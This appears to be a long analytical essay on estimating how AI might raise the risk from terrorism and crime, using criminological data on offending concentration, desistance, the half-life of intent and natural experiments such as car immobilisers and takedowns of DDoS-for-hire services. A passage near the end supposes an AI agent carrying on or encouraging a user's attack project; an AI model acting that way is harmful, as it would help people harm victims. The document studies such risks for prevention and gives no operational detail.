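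In another of his scenarios, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous pathogens. The number of able people stays at 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths per year rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mostly because the average epidemic kills four times as many people. A study that counted only how many people AI had made able would miss this increase in deaths.

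The absolute figures deserve much less weight than these comparisons. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic in the main scenario runs from 0.15% to almost 13%. The six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed his work gave similar central estimates, but they could see his and faced the same shortage of data.

### Why averages mislead

The worked example gives each type of attack a fixed severity. In reality severity varies, and when its distribution has a heavy tail, the average can depend almost entirely on events that nobody has seen. Suppose that 999 attacks in 1,000 kill ten people and one kills a million, so the true average is about 1,010 deaths. A researcher with records of 100 attacks has a 90% chance of finding only small ones and concluding that the average is ten, which is a hundred times too low. If the records include one large attack,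 the estimate will be about 10,000, which is ten times too high. The researcher can't tell from the records alone whether the estimate is too low or too high.

This can hide which group is more dangerous. Suppose novices carry out 20 attacks for every one by a skilled person, each killing ten people. Skilled attacks usually kill ten as well, but one in 1,000 kills a million. In most records of 100 or so attacks, both groups would look equally lethal per attack, and novices would seem to cause 95% of the deaths. Yet the expected death toll is 1,010 for each skilled attack and 200 for the 20 novice attacks combined, so skilled attackers would account for more than 80% of expected deaths. AI could nearly double the expected deaths from skilled attacks by raising the chance of a huge attack from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, and years might pass before anyone noticed.

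Epidemic records show a milder form of the same problem. Righetti compares several estimates of the average death toll in an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, and most lie between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the range falls to 0.4–1.1 million. A small chance of an enormous epidemic therefore accounts for much of the average. These estimates don't measure how severity has varied in actual terrorist attacks.

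*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard insurance model whose assumptions avoid these difficulties. Damaging events occur at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss drawn from the same distribution, however many events there are. Expected losses are then the rate multiplied by the average loss. In the simplest version, losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. The paper uses this model as a starting point for a more elaborate one. The simple model would poorly describe a population in which skilled people attack rarely but do far more harm.

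Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, made a related criticism of the formulas American agencies used to set counterterrorism priorities. Multiplying average threat, average vulnerability and average consequence leaves out the correlations among them, which can reverse the ranking of the risks. The remedy is to multiply within each group of attackers and then add the results. This works only if each group is uniform enough, and a "skilled" group containing both a competent graduate student and a world-class weapons scientist may not be.

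Averages can also make uplift look trivial. In the worked example, AI raises the share of able adults from 0.01% to 1%, which produces the hundredfold increase in people with both intent and ability. A trial that gave this AI to 100 randomly chosen adults would have a 37% chance of including nobody who could complete the task. Even if one person could, the average improvement would be only one percentage point, which most readers would find reassuring.

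### What evidence can settle

The number of people with intent is probably the hardest input to measure. For science graduates, Righetti started from roughly two past cases in 30 years that seemed comparable, and the answers to a survey of experts and forecasters ranged from about 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year. But the overall level of intent doesn't affect which group matters more, because if everyone became ten times as likely to want an attack, the harm added by each group would rise tenfold. Intent affects the ranking only through the difference between skilled and unskilled people, and the backgrounds of past attackers provide some evidence about that difference.

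Follow-through is easier to study, using criminal careers and records of failed plots. Natural experiments can show whether making a crime easier attracts new people or leads existing offenders to commit it more often. In the cyberattack models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI increased risk through the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, and none of the four was the main factor. Studying only one could therefore miss much of the effect.

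Controlled trials can measure how much ability people gain from AI, provided the results cover the best performers as well as the average. They can also test, on harmless tasks, whether skill still matters when people have AI. If novices with AI do about as well as experts with AI, the severity of an attack may no longer depend much on the attacker's skill, and the larger number of novices becomes the main concern. If experts with AI stay far ahead, it would take many novice attacks to do as much harm as one expert attack. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a trial that gives AI only to novices.

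## Studies of how few people commit most crime

Researchers have measured attempts per person for longer than any other quantity in the model. Since the 1970s, criminologists have counted how often the same people appear in police files, court registers and surveys. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary crime such as theft, robbery and assault.

### The Philadelphia cohorts

In *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin followed all 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from their tenth to their eighteenth birthdays. They counted police contacts, including those that an officer settled without an arrest. Wolfgang reports in *Delinquency in Two Birth Cohorts* (1983) that 3,475 boys had at least one contact and together committed 10,214 offences. The 627 chronic offenders, who each had five or more contacts, made up 6% of the cohort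 and committed 52% of the offences.

The chronic offenders committed an even larger share of serious crime. Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1985), in a report also called *Delinquency in Two Birth Cohorts*, attributed 71% of homicides and 82% of robberies to them. The researchers also repeated the study with 13,160 boys born in 1958, of whom 7.5% were chronic offenders and committed 61% of the offences. Part of that increase may come from the fixed cut-off of five offences. The later boys averaged 1.16 offences each, against 1.03 in the first cohort, so more of them would have reached five even if offending had been no more concentrated. Among some 14,000 girls in the later cohort, 1% were chronic offenders, and they committed 27% of the girls' offences.

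Studies elsewhere have also found that a few people commit much of the crime. In Racine, Wisconsin, 7% of about 1,300 children born in 1942 accounted for 51% of police contacts up to age 32, according to *Early Precursors of Frequent Offending*. A systematic review that pooled 27 studies of offenders found that the most active 10% committed about 41% of the crimes, and the most active 20% about 58%. In the whole population, most of whom never offend, 20% of people commit roughly 80% of crime. People sometimes apply that figure to offenders alone, which overstates how concentrated crime is among them.

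### Sweden, and what chance alone would produce

*The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) used national registers to find every violent conviction between 1973 and 2004 among 2,393,765 people born in Sweden from 1958 to 1980. It left out sexual offences, which may have different causes. The 24,342 people with three or more convictions, 1% of those studied, accounted for 63% of the 234,383 convictions.

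Comparing the 63% with the 1% exaggerates the result, because violent convictions are rare and a small group would hold many of them even if everyone were equally violent. The 2,393,765 people had 234,383 convictions, a mean of 0.098 each. If convictions fell on people at random, the number per person would follow a Poisson distribution, so e^(−0.098), or 90.7%, of people would have none and about 9.3% would have at least one. The top 1% would consist of the 0.45% of people with two or more, plus some of those with one, and they would hold about 15% of all convictions.

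| | If convictions fell at random | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one conviction | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| People with three or more | about 350 | 24,342 |
| Share of convictions held by the top 1% | 15% | 63% |
| Chance of a second conviction after a first | 5% | 44% |

The top 1% hold about four times as many convictions as chance would give them. This is because somebody with one conviction was about nine times as likely to get another as chance would predict, as the last row shows. In the 1945 Philadelphia cohort, chance would give about 40 boys with five or more contacts, but the actual number was 627.

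Concentration figures mean less for rarer crimes. If 20 people in a country of 100 million each carried out one mass shooting, 0.00002% of the population would account for all the shootings, even though nobody had carried out more than one.

In Sweden the risk of another conviction rose with each one, from 44% after the first to 59% after the second, 68% after the third and 80% after the seventh. This may be because people differ in how violent they are, and those who reach a seventh conviction are mostly those who were always likely to. Each conviction could also make the next more likely, for example if the person loses a job because of it. The figures fit either explanation, or both together.

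### Asking offenders: the RAND inmate surveys

Convictions miss most crimes, so in 1978 RAND researchers surveyed nearly 2,200 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas about the crimes they had committed in the one to two years before their arrest. They divided each man's crimes by the time he had been free to get his offending frequency, λ. Half of the men who committed robbery committed about five a year or fewer, while the top tenth committed at least 87 a year.

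Some of that gap came from how RAND handled vague or incomplete answers. The researchers often averaged the highest and lowest rates that a man's answers could support, so one very high figure could dominate the result. Visher's *The Rand Inmate Survey* reanalysed the answers with more cautious rules. The median fell to 3.8 robberies a year and the threshold for the top tenth fell to 72. The mean was 43, and together her figures imply that the top tenth committed at least 65% of the robberies.

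The highest rates are also the least reliable. A man who committed ten burglaries in his only month of freedom would get a rate of 120 a year, though he might not have kept up that pace. Visher found that 13% of the robbers who had been free for six months or less had rates of 100 or more, against 6% of those free for over 18 months. When she kept only the men whose answers were unambiguous, the top tenth started at 43 robberies a year and the median was 2.8. The distribution was still highly skewed, but the numbers at the top depended heavily on the analysts' choices.

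Prisoners aren't typical offenders. Frequent offenders have more chances to get caught, and courts give them longer sentences. RAND's weighting partly corrected for sentence length, but it couldn't account for offenders who had avoided prison.

### Skewed or heavy-tailed?

All these distributions are skewed. Whether they have heavy tails in the strict sense is less clear.

Cook, Ormerod and Cooper (2003), in *Scaling Behaviour in the Number of Criminal Acts Committed by Individuals*, argue that the number of crimes per person follows a power law. They used the convictions of 395 boys from a working-class part of London and the offences that about 1,500 Pittsburgh schoolboys admitted to in interviews. In the London data, the power law's error was 12% of the average observed frequency, compared with 27% for an exponential curve. The power law also fit the Pittsburgh data better, but by a smaller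 margin.

But they tested only those two curves, and their method, least squares, gives most weight to the low counts, where most of the boys are, so the fit is weak evidence about the tail. When they left out boys with no offences, the exponents came to about 1. A power law with an exponent of 1 can't continue indefinitely, because its frequencies would add up to infinity, so the real distribution has to fall faster at some point.

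The counts that Falk and colleagues published allow a rough check on a much larger population, and they show that the Swedish distribution lies between an exponential and a power law. Under an exponential, the same share of people would go on from each conviction to the next, but the share rises, as described above, so high counts are more common than an exponential would predict. A power law would keep the same share each time the number of convictions doubled, but 44% of offenders reached two convictions, 40% of those reached four, 33% of those reached eight and only 21% of those reached 16. Beyond about 19 convictions, the share going on to another stays close to 87%, as in an exponential tail.

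The top 1% of Swedish violent offenders had 9% of the convictions. That is much closer to the 5.6% in the earlier exponential example than to the 53% in the Pareto one. These convictions are skewed but probably not heavy-tailed.

RAND's self-reports look more like a heavy-tailed distribution than an exponential one. An exponential distribution with a mean of 43 robberies a year would have a median of 30, but the actual median was below four. Still, one man can commit only so many robberies in a year, so the tail must end somewhere. It may be long enough to matter in practice without being mathematically heavy.

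### Detection, luck and the trouble with prediction

Studies based on records count only the people who get caught, so they can misstate how concentrated crime is. If the police watch people they already know, a few people will account for many of the arrests, and crime will look more concentrated than it is. If the most active offenders are good at avoiding arrest, it will look less concentrated.

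Records that miss most crimes can still reflect the pattern of offending, provided each crime has the same chance of coming to light. *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets* (2022), which analyses reports of offenders on the messaging app Snapchat, found that a random sample of incidents drawn from a power law still looks very much like a power law. Unequal chances distort that pattern, and Greenwood and Turner (1987), in *Selective Incapacitation Revisited*, found signs of them among RAND's Californian prisoners. By the prisoners' own accounts, each crime by the men with high offending rates had about a 2% chance of leading to arrest, against about 6% for the others. If those accounts are accurate, arrest records make offending look more equal than it is. But a man who exaggerates his crimes will also appear to have a low risk of arrest, and Greenwood and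 Turner couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Self-reports both overstate and understate crime. Over a quarter of the convicted robbers in the RAND survey said they had committed no robberies in the period before their arrest. In response to criticism of official data, Falk and colleagues argue that different measures of violent crime are closely related, and that the choice of source affects the measured level of crime more than it affects who is found to be at risk. Surveys and registers also both find strong skew, which makes it unlikely that policing explains all of it.

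Researchers also identify the most active offenders after the fact. If 1,000 people all have the same tendency to offend, averaging two offences a year each, about 53 of them will by chance commit five or more in a given year and account for 14% of the offences. The next year, those 53 will commit about 5%, the same as any other 53 people. This regression to the mean makes past concentration a poor guide to the future. Some frequent offenders will also have stopped for good, especially those whom the psychologist Terrie Moffitt called adolescence-limited.

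The table shows that luck alone can't explain the Swedish figures, but luck could still explain part of them. The size of that part matters a great deal to anyone who wants to act on the finding. In the 1980s American researchers argued over a policy called selective incapacitation, which would give long sentences to the offenders likely to commit the most crimes and short sentences to the rest. Peter Greenwood of RAND proposed identifying the high-rate offenders with a seven-point scale, which gave one point each for factors such as an earlier conviction for the same crime, a conviction before age 16, drug use and unemployment. Offenders who scored four or more were predicted to commit crimes at a high rate. He estimated that the policy could cut robberies in California by up to 20% without increasing the number of prisoners.

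According to Visher's review of the debate, 55% of the people whom the scale marked as high-rate offenders, and would have kept in prison longest, were not in fact high-rate. That is better than guessing, since only the top quarter counted as high-rate. But the scale was tested on crimes that the men had already committed, and critics expected it to do worse on new offenders and on future crimes. They also objected that it was unjust to lengthen a sentence because of unemployment or crimes not yet committed. In Texas, which had few high-rate offenders in its prisons, the same kind of policy would have increased robberies.

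Greenwood and Turner then followed some of the Californian prisoners after their release. The robbers whom the scale marked as high-rate had reported committing three times as many robberies before prison as the other robbers. Over the two years after release, the police arrested the high-rate robbers and burglars only 1.4 times as often as the rest. How often a man said he had offended before prison did not correlate with how often the police arrested him afterwards.

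The scale did better with about 2,700 young men released from Californian youth institutions. Greenwood and Turner used a shorter version, based partly on arrests in the first two years after release, to predict arrests in the next two years. Those it classified as high-rate averaged 2.7 arrests a year, against 1.2 for the others. So there seem to be lasting differences between groups of offenders, even though it is hard to identify the right individuals in advance. An AI company trying to withhold help only from the most prolific offenders would face the same difficulty, and would usually know much less about its users than a court knows about a defendant.

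Concentration can also make prevention look easier than it is. Ending every violent career after the third conviction would have prevented 32% of convictions. Falk and colleagues put the share at 53%, but they include the first three convictions of everyone who went on to a fourth, which the policy would come too late to prevent. A 32% reduction is still large, but achieving it would require the policy to work on all 24,342 people who reached a third conviction.

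### What AI could add

These studies suggest that if AI makes a crime faster or easier to repeat, most of the increase could come from people who already offend often. Suppose a tool had doubled the offending of every boy in the 1945 Philadelphia cohort. The 627 chronic offenders would have added 5,305 offences, and the other 2,848 delinquents would have added 4,909. For the tool to add as many offences by drawing new people into crime as it did through the chronic offenders, more than 80% of the 6,470 boys with no police contacts would have had to commit one each.

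AI's effect depends largely on the crime. A chatbot can't do much to speed up a street robbery, because the robber still has to be there, but software can write a fraudster's messages and keep many conversations going at once. Fraud was already concentrated among a few offenders in 1978. Half of the RAND inmates who committed fraud did so about five times a year or less, while the top tenth did so at least 258 times. For assault, the figures were about two and 13. The crimes that AI could most easily multiply may therefore be the ones in which a few people already do most of the offending.

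Weak evidence suggests that online offending is also concentrated among a few people. *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets* finds that the number of user reports per offender on Snapchat closely follows a power law. Online offenders can approach many targets without travelling, so the distribution may have a longer tail than in street crime. But the behaviour reported on a messaging app is very different from network intrusion or ransomware, so the finding may not apply to professional cybercriminals.

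Frequent offenders also commit many kinds of crime. RAND's most serious group was made up of men who committed robbery and assault and also dealt drugs. *Varieties of Criminal Behavior* (Chaiken, Chaiken and Peterson, 1982) found that these men often committed burglaries and thefts at higher rates than the men who specialised in those crimes. The Swedes with 11 or more violent convictions averaged 16.5 violent convictions and 51 for other crimes. *Offending Trajectories in Violent Offenders* (Tärnhäll, Björk and colleagues, 2022) summarises research that found violent offenders tend to offend frequently rather than specialise in violence, and that most of their crimes are nonviolent. People who already commit many kinds of crime might well take up a new one if AI made it simple and profitable.

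Few of these prolific offenders seem to have much technical skill. Greenwood and Turner read police reports on 11 of the RAND inmates and found little sign of competence, with evidence of planning in only five of 34 incidents. One man tried to rob a shopper in a car park and drove off in his own vehicle. Another broke into a fire department vehicle outside the fire captain's house, sat in it for several minutes, then left with a radio. Arrest reports overrepresent crimes that went wrong, and 11 men is a tiny sample. But the Swedish registers suggest something similar about the most persistent offenders. Of those with 11 or more violent convictions, 60% had a hospital diagnosis of a substance use disorder, and they were more than eight times as likely as non-offenders to have left school with a grade missing.

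These men could have the most to gain from AI, since it could supply the skills they lack. That is plausible for a scam that takes an afternoon, but much less plausible for an attack that takes months of patient, sober work.

It is also unclear whether frequent offenders do more harm per crime. In Philadelphia, they committed a larger share of the serious crimes than of the minor ones. But in Sweden, aggravated offences such as murder and aggravated assault made up 65% of violent convictions among people who had one or two of them, and 50% among people who had 11 or more.

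The studies offer very little guidance on rare mass attacks. Someone who spends years preparing a single attack may have no police record, and would then be among the boys with no police contacts in a study like the one in Philadelphia.

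## Desistance and how long intent lasts

An attack that takes two years to prepare will happen only if the attacker still wants to carry it out by then. Amodei's patience objection therefore depends on how long people stick to a single plan. Criminologists know much less about this than about how long people keep committing crimes, which they have studied by following offenders from childhood into old age.

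### The age-crime curve

Desistance is the process by which a person stops offending. Rocque (2021), in *But What Does It Mean?*, describes it as a decline in someone's underlying risk of antisocial conduct, and uses "termination" for the end of the criminal career. A temporary pause in offending can easily look like either. In one of the first long-term studies, by the Harvard researchers Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, 80% of the men reoffended within five years of their release, and a follow-up of a few months would have missed many of them. Rocque warns that studies shorter than nine or ten years may not capture the whole process.

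Across many countries and periods, crime rises steeply in adolescence, peaks in the late teens or early twenties and then declines. Criminologists call this pattern the age-crime curve. Adolphe Quetelet had described the decline by 1831. According to research cited in *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior* (Moffitt, 1993), official crime rates peak at about age 17, the number of active offenders falls by more than half by the early twenties, and almost 85% of former delinquents have stopped offending by 28. If the same fraction of active offenders stopped each year from age 17, the number still active would halve about every four years.

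The teenage peak in offending could mean that more people offend, or that the same few offend more often. English and American studies support the first explanation, so most teenage offenders are willing to break the law for only a few years.

### Whether persistent offenders stop

Moffitt argued that the age-crime curve combines two groups. Life-course-persistent offenders, fewer than 10% of males, behave badly from early childhood, which she traced to neuropsychological problems made worse by a difficult upbringing. Adolescence-limited offenders are far more numerous. They are physically mature but don't yet have adult privileges, so they copy delinquent peers for a few years, and most stop when they take on adult roles.

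Her main evidence came from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers followed 1,037 children born in 1972–73. About 5% of the boys were above average for antisocial behaviour at all seven assessments between the ages of 3 and 15. About a third of the sample began offending between 11 and 15. By 15 these newcomers were breaking as many kinds of law as the first group, and as often, so a teenager's recent offences were a poor guide to how long the offending would last.

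Moffitt (2018), in *Male antisocial behaviour in adolescence and beyond*, reports that 55% of the life-course-persistent men had a conviction between the ages of 26 and 38, compared with 30% of the adolescence-limited men and 18% of all the men in the study. The 55% is probably too low as a measure of persistence, because a quarter of that group had spent time in prison, where they couldn't get further convictions.

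The sociologists Robert Sampson and John Laub drew a different conclusion from a much longer follow-up, which traced reform-school boys from the Gluecks' earlier study to age 70. Some offended for far longer than others, but everyone's offending fell steeply with age, and even chronic offenders rarely committed crimes late in life. Childhood risk factors predicted fairly well how much a man would offend, but, as Tärnhäll and colleagues explain, they didn't sort the men into distinct paths. Sampson and Laub gave more weight to turning points in adult life, such as marriage and steady work.

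Moffitt's review cites more than 100 longitudinal studies that found groups resembling hers, and a Dutch study of over 5,000 offenders found a few who still received regular convictions in their seventies. But the boundaries of the groups are unclear, and estimates of the adolescence-limited share of the population ranged from 4% to 82% across 55 studies. *Research Review*, a re-evaluation of the theory, points out that the Dunedin study also contained a "recovery" group as large as the persistent one. Other studies have since confirmed that some children's severe conduct problems stop in adolescence. Adolescence-limited offenders also do not always recover fully. *Mid-life outcomes of young people’s antisocial behavior*, which followed people born in Britain in 1970, found that those whose antisocial behaviour began in adolescence still had a higher risk of arrest and other problems at 46.

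Sampson and Laub seem to be right that most persistent offenders eventually stop, though illness, early death and prison also remove some of them from the records. Stopping can take a long time. Tärnhäll and colleagues followed 266 Swedish men who had gone to prison for violence between the ages of 18 and 25, and four of the five paths they identified showed persistent offending. The men were 28 on average when the follow-up ended, so many may have stopped since. A decline in offending spread over decades does little to protect potential victims from someone planning an attack that takes a year or two.

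### Persistent offenders and persistent effort

Gottfredson and Hirschi's *A General Theory of Crime* (1990) gives a simpler account, in which the essential element of criminality is a lack of self-control. They thought that this trait forms in childhood and stays stable for life, while everyone's offending declines with age. On this view, Moffitt's two groups are unnecessary, and marriage or a new job should affect offending much less than Sampson and Laub believe.

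Self-control predicts crime, but far from perfectly. Pratt and Cullen (2000), in *Empirical Status of Gottfredson and Hirschi's General Theory of Crime*, found that it was an important predictor but had a weaker effect in studies that followed people over time. Vazsonyi, Mikuška and Kelley (2017), in *It's Time*, pooled 99 later studies and found that low self-control had a correlation with deviance of 0.415 when both were measured at once and 0.345 in studies that followed people over time. The difference was not statistically significant. Correlations of that size account for 12% to 17% of the variation in deviance between people.

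Sampson's recent work in Chicago suggests that the number of people willing to offend and how long they stay willing can differ even between groups born about a decade apart. Among more than 1,000 people, those born in the early to mid-1980s had twice the arrest rate at age 20 of those born in the mid-1990s. Sampson said in the Harvard Gazette's *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026) that children with high self-control in the older groups had the same arrest rate at 20 as children with low self-control in the youngest group. Policing explains part of the difference, since drug arrests in Chicago fell by 70% while drug use stayed flat, but gun use also differed by a factor of two. Arrests in the older groups also continued until later in life, Sampson said in Vital City's *Does When We're Born Make Us Who We Are?*.

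Low self-control, as Gottfredson and Hirschi describe it, includes giving up easily on tasks. Someone can therefore offend persistently for 20 years without ever finishing anything that takes a month. The four-year figure above describes how long people keep committing crimes of some kind, and the half-life of any one plan must be far shorter for impulsive people.

If self-control theory is broadly right, the people most willing to break the law tend to be the least able to finish a long project. But if self-control and deviance both followed bell curves, the correlations Vazsonyi and colleagues found would imply that roughly a quarter of the most deviant tenth of people have above-average self-control.

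### Hackers and extremists

The evidence on when hackers stop is patchy. Britain's National Crime Agency found that suspects in cybercrime investigations averaged 17 years old in 2015, against 37 in drugs cases, according to Security Magazine. Red Hot Cyber's *Digital Crime Among Teenagers* describes an official analysis which concluded that early interest in hacking often fades by the age of 20. But ITPro's *The rise of teen hackers ‘makes for a good headline’* reports that people aged 35 to 44 made up 37% of the cases in the security company Orange Cyberdefense's analysis of 418 publicly announced police actions from 2021 to mid-2025. The British teenagers can't have aged into that group, since someone who was 17 in 2015 was only 27 in 2025. Perhaps the police investigate a lot of teenage dabbling but mostly announce bigger cases, which tend to involve older and more businesslike criminals.

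Most members of cybercrime forums are active only briefly, according to research summarised in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026). This is weak evidence of desistance, because a member who becomes inactive may have changed accounts or never committed a crime.

The usual turning points may also work differently online. In *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course*, Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues (2018) compared 870 Dutch adults suspected of cybercrime with 1.14 million suspected of traditional crime. They argue that crimes such as hacking challenge the established explanations of why people offend at some times of life and not others. For example, a steady job leaves less time for burglary but might give a hacker access to more computers.

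Good figures on violent extremists are harder to find. Specialists distinguish disengagement (giving up violence) from deradicalisation (giving up the beliefs behind it), and people can disengage while keeping their beliefs. Some extremists persist for years. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent and planted bombs in the United States from 1978 to 1995.

Cases like his are weak evidence of how long intent usually lasts, because patient people are much more likely to end up in the records. Someone who drops an idea after two weeks and tells nobody leaves no trace, so nobody knows what share of plots end that way. Even the plots that police uncover are a biased sample. Suppose 90 of 100 plotters give up after a month, the other ten keep going for two years, and police have a 2% chance each month of discovering each active plot. Police would find about 1.8 of the short plots and 3.8 of the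 long ones, so about two-thirds of the known plots would come from the most patient tenth of plotters.

Without such records, researchers have to estimate how long would-be bioterrorists persist. Righetti's figures imply that people give up more slowly as time goes on. Between the first month and the third, the number still trying halves about every five weeks. From then until the end of the year, it halves about every four and a half months. One would expect this slowdown if the easily discouraged leave first.

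### How much a faster project adds

The effect of speed is easiest to see if people lose their intent at a constant rate. With a half-life of h months, the share who still hold the intent after t months is

share still willing = 2^(−t/h)

Cutting a project from T months to t months multiplies the number of people who still want to finish it by 2^((T − t)/h), where h is the half-life of intent in months. The table applies this formula to a two-year project that AI shortens to one month. The half-lives are assumptions. Six months might describe a passing grievance and ten years a settled ideology, while four years is the rough figure for ordinary offending.

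| Assumed half-life of intent | Still willing after two years | Still willing after one month | Increase in completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 89% | about 14-fold |
| 4 years | 71% | 99% | 39% |
| 10 years | 87% | 99% | 14% |

So speed matters most for people whose intent is brief. A cut from two years to one month is an extreme case, though, because AI can't shorten every part of a project. If AI made half the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, a two-year project would still take about 13 months. Among people whose intent has a six-month half-life, the number who finish would then rise about 3.5-fold instead of 14-fold.

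A real population would contain both kinds of people. Suppose that 100 people have the intent and ability to attack, and that the intent has a half-life of six months in 90 of them and ten years in the other ten. If the project took two years, about 14 people would still be willing at the end, nine of them from the longer-lasting group. If it took one month, about 90 would still be willing, ten of them from that group. The faster project would therefore produce about six times as many attackers, most of them people who would otherwise have lost interest.

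Speed still helps ideologues, because a shorter project gives the police less time to find it. If the police again had a 2% chance of discovering the plot each month, 62% of two-year projects would escape discovery, compared with 98% of one-month projects. Including this effect raises the gain for people with a ten-year half-life from 14% to about 80%. Committed people have also had longer to acquire skills and equipment, so they may do more harm per attack, and AI could add to that harm without saving them any time.

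### Whether AI could supply the patience

An AI assistant might also keep a project going after the person behind it would have given up, for example by doing the work itself. If an AI agent can run for weeks while its user does something else, the user has to stay willing only while the project needs their attention, which has the same effect as shortening the project. This is plausible for computer crime, where software can do much of the work, but far less plausible for anything that requires laboratory work, because the user would still have to keep going to the lab.

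The assistant might instead keep the person motivated, by breaking a discouraging task into small steps or by encouraging them late at night. There seems to be no direct evidence that AI has sustained anyone's effort towards a serious attack in this way. The closest evidence is probably the opinion of the threat-assessment specialists who told Mother Jones that chatbots can speed up violent thinking. But getting someone to act sooner is different from keeping them at work for a year. A chatbot that refused to help or argued back might also discourage the person.

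Intent can also return after it fades. The sociologist David Matza argued in 1964 that most delinquents drift in and out of crime without being committed to it, a view that Rocque discusses. If an assistant kept a record of an abandoned project, the person could resume it more easily the next time they were angry enough. Assuming that intent decays with a constant half-life would then understate the danger.

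Researchers could test much of this with a harmless task. They could assign volunteers a tedious project lasting several months, give half of them an AI assistant, and count how many in each half were still working on it at the end.

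## Natural experiments: what happens when crime becomes easier or harder

Natural experiments on barriers to crime include a law that made cars harder to steal, videos that showed people how to steal them, and police operations against websites that sell cyberattacks.

### Opportunity and displacement

One school of criminology holds that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, if only roughly, so small changes in how hard a crime is can greatly change how many people commit it. Marcus Felson and Ronald Clarke summed up the idea in the title of a 1998 paper, *Opportunity Makes the Thief*. Situational crime prevention applies this idea by trying to make crimes harder or riskier without changing the people who might commit them.

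The opposing view is that a determined offender will find another way, which criminologists call displacement. A burglar who can't get into one house will try the one next door, so a better lock moves the burglary without preventing it. If displacement were complete, people who want to do harm would already be doing about as much as they wanted, and AI would mostly change their methods. If opportunity matters more, AI could lead to crimes by people who would otherwise have committed none.

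*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) points out that displacement takes work, because a thief who knows one method has to learn another, look for different targets or take up a different crime. The paper cites a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers to support the conclusion that displacement, where it happens at all, is often limited.

### Cars that are harder to steal

An immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, and manufacturers had begun to fit them as standard a few years earlier. Van Ours and Vollaard followed thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Because different models got the device in different years, they could separate its effect from those of a car's age and general crime trends.

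Cars with an immobiliser had about half the theft risk of comparable cars without one. (The working paper reports a 72% reduction, but that is the change in the logarithm of the theft rate, which corresponds to a 51% fall.) Part of this difference came from thieves switching to older, unprotected cars, thefts of which rose by about 30%, though that estimate is imprecise. The peer-reviewed version, *The engine immobiliser*, estimates a 40% reduction after allowing for this displacement. Australia made immobilisers compulsory in 2001, and *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia* (Kriven and Ziersch, 2007) also found fewer thefts of new cars and some shift to older ones.

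So some thieves switched to other cars, but many thefts didn't happen at all. Motorcycle theft, an obvious alternative, kept falling in the Netherlands throughout the period.

The effect was larger for cheaper cars. Van Ours and Vollaard's estimates imply that, allowing for displacement, thefts fell by about half in the two cheapest classes of car, by a little under 30% for compact and mid-size cars, and by only 15% for executive cars, which is not distinguishable from no effect. Cheap cars parked on the street attract joyriders and people who need a way home after a night out, while professionals steal expensive cars to sell. Some expensive cars may have had an immobiliser before it became standard, which would hide part of the effect on them. Still, the most likely explanation is that the immobiliser deterred opportunists much more than professionals.

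Professionals also had more ways to get around the device. Some stole the keys first, and about ten years after the device appeared, thieves worked out how to defeat it electronically. That took preparation and technical knowledge, so it was of little use to occasional thieves.

### Buying an attack instead of learning how

A market removed much of the need for skill in computer crime long before AI did. Hughes and colleagues describe how this happened. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and sometimes caused a great deal of disruption. Beginners then started using tools written by others. The tools were hard to operate, so sellers began charging for help with them, and eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell access. Under this arrangement, called cybercrime-as-a-service, one group might specialise in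 breaking into computers and another in renting out machines it has already hijacked, and the customer needs very little besides money.

One of the cheapest products is a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or an internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that services sell a month of unlimited attacks for about $20. These services carry out hundreds of thousands of attacks a year. Most last only five to ten minutes, and typical uses include disrupting a school's online exams or knocking an opponent out of a video game. So when attacks stopped requiring skill, harm increased a lot, but most of it was minor.

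A beginner with $20 could already launch this kind of attack, so a chatbot that helps them build their own tool provides little uplift. There is no comparable shop for biological weapons, so AI could make a larger difference there if it can supply what's missing.

Police have tried several times to close the shops. In December 2018 the FBI seized the websites of 15 services. Vu and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that attacks fell for a few weeks, but *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which measured traffic at large network operators, found no significant change in the number of attacks or in the attack traffic reaching victims.

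In a larger operation in December 2022, police took down 48 of the largest services, about half of those operating. Global attacks fell by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most. Some of the drop may have been the usual lull around Christmas. In May 2023 police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, typically within two days, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

Of the 48 services, 23 never returned after the 2022 operation, and the new websites of those that did drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. But the two biggest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that sellers reported, survived both operations, and new small ones appeared, so customers who lost one seller only had to find another.

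The availability of substitutes probably explains why the immobiliser worked for a decade and the takedowns for a few weeks. Every new car had an immobiliser, so a joyrider who wanted a new car had no easy alternative. The takedowns left half the shops open, so customers could go elsewhere. A rule that restricts harmful help from some AI systems could have the same weakness if an equally capable system without safeguards is easy to find.

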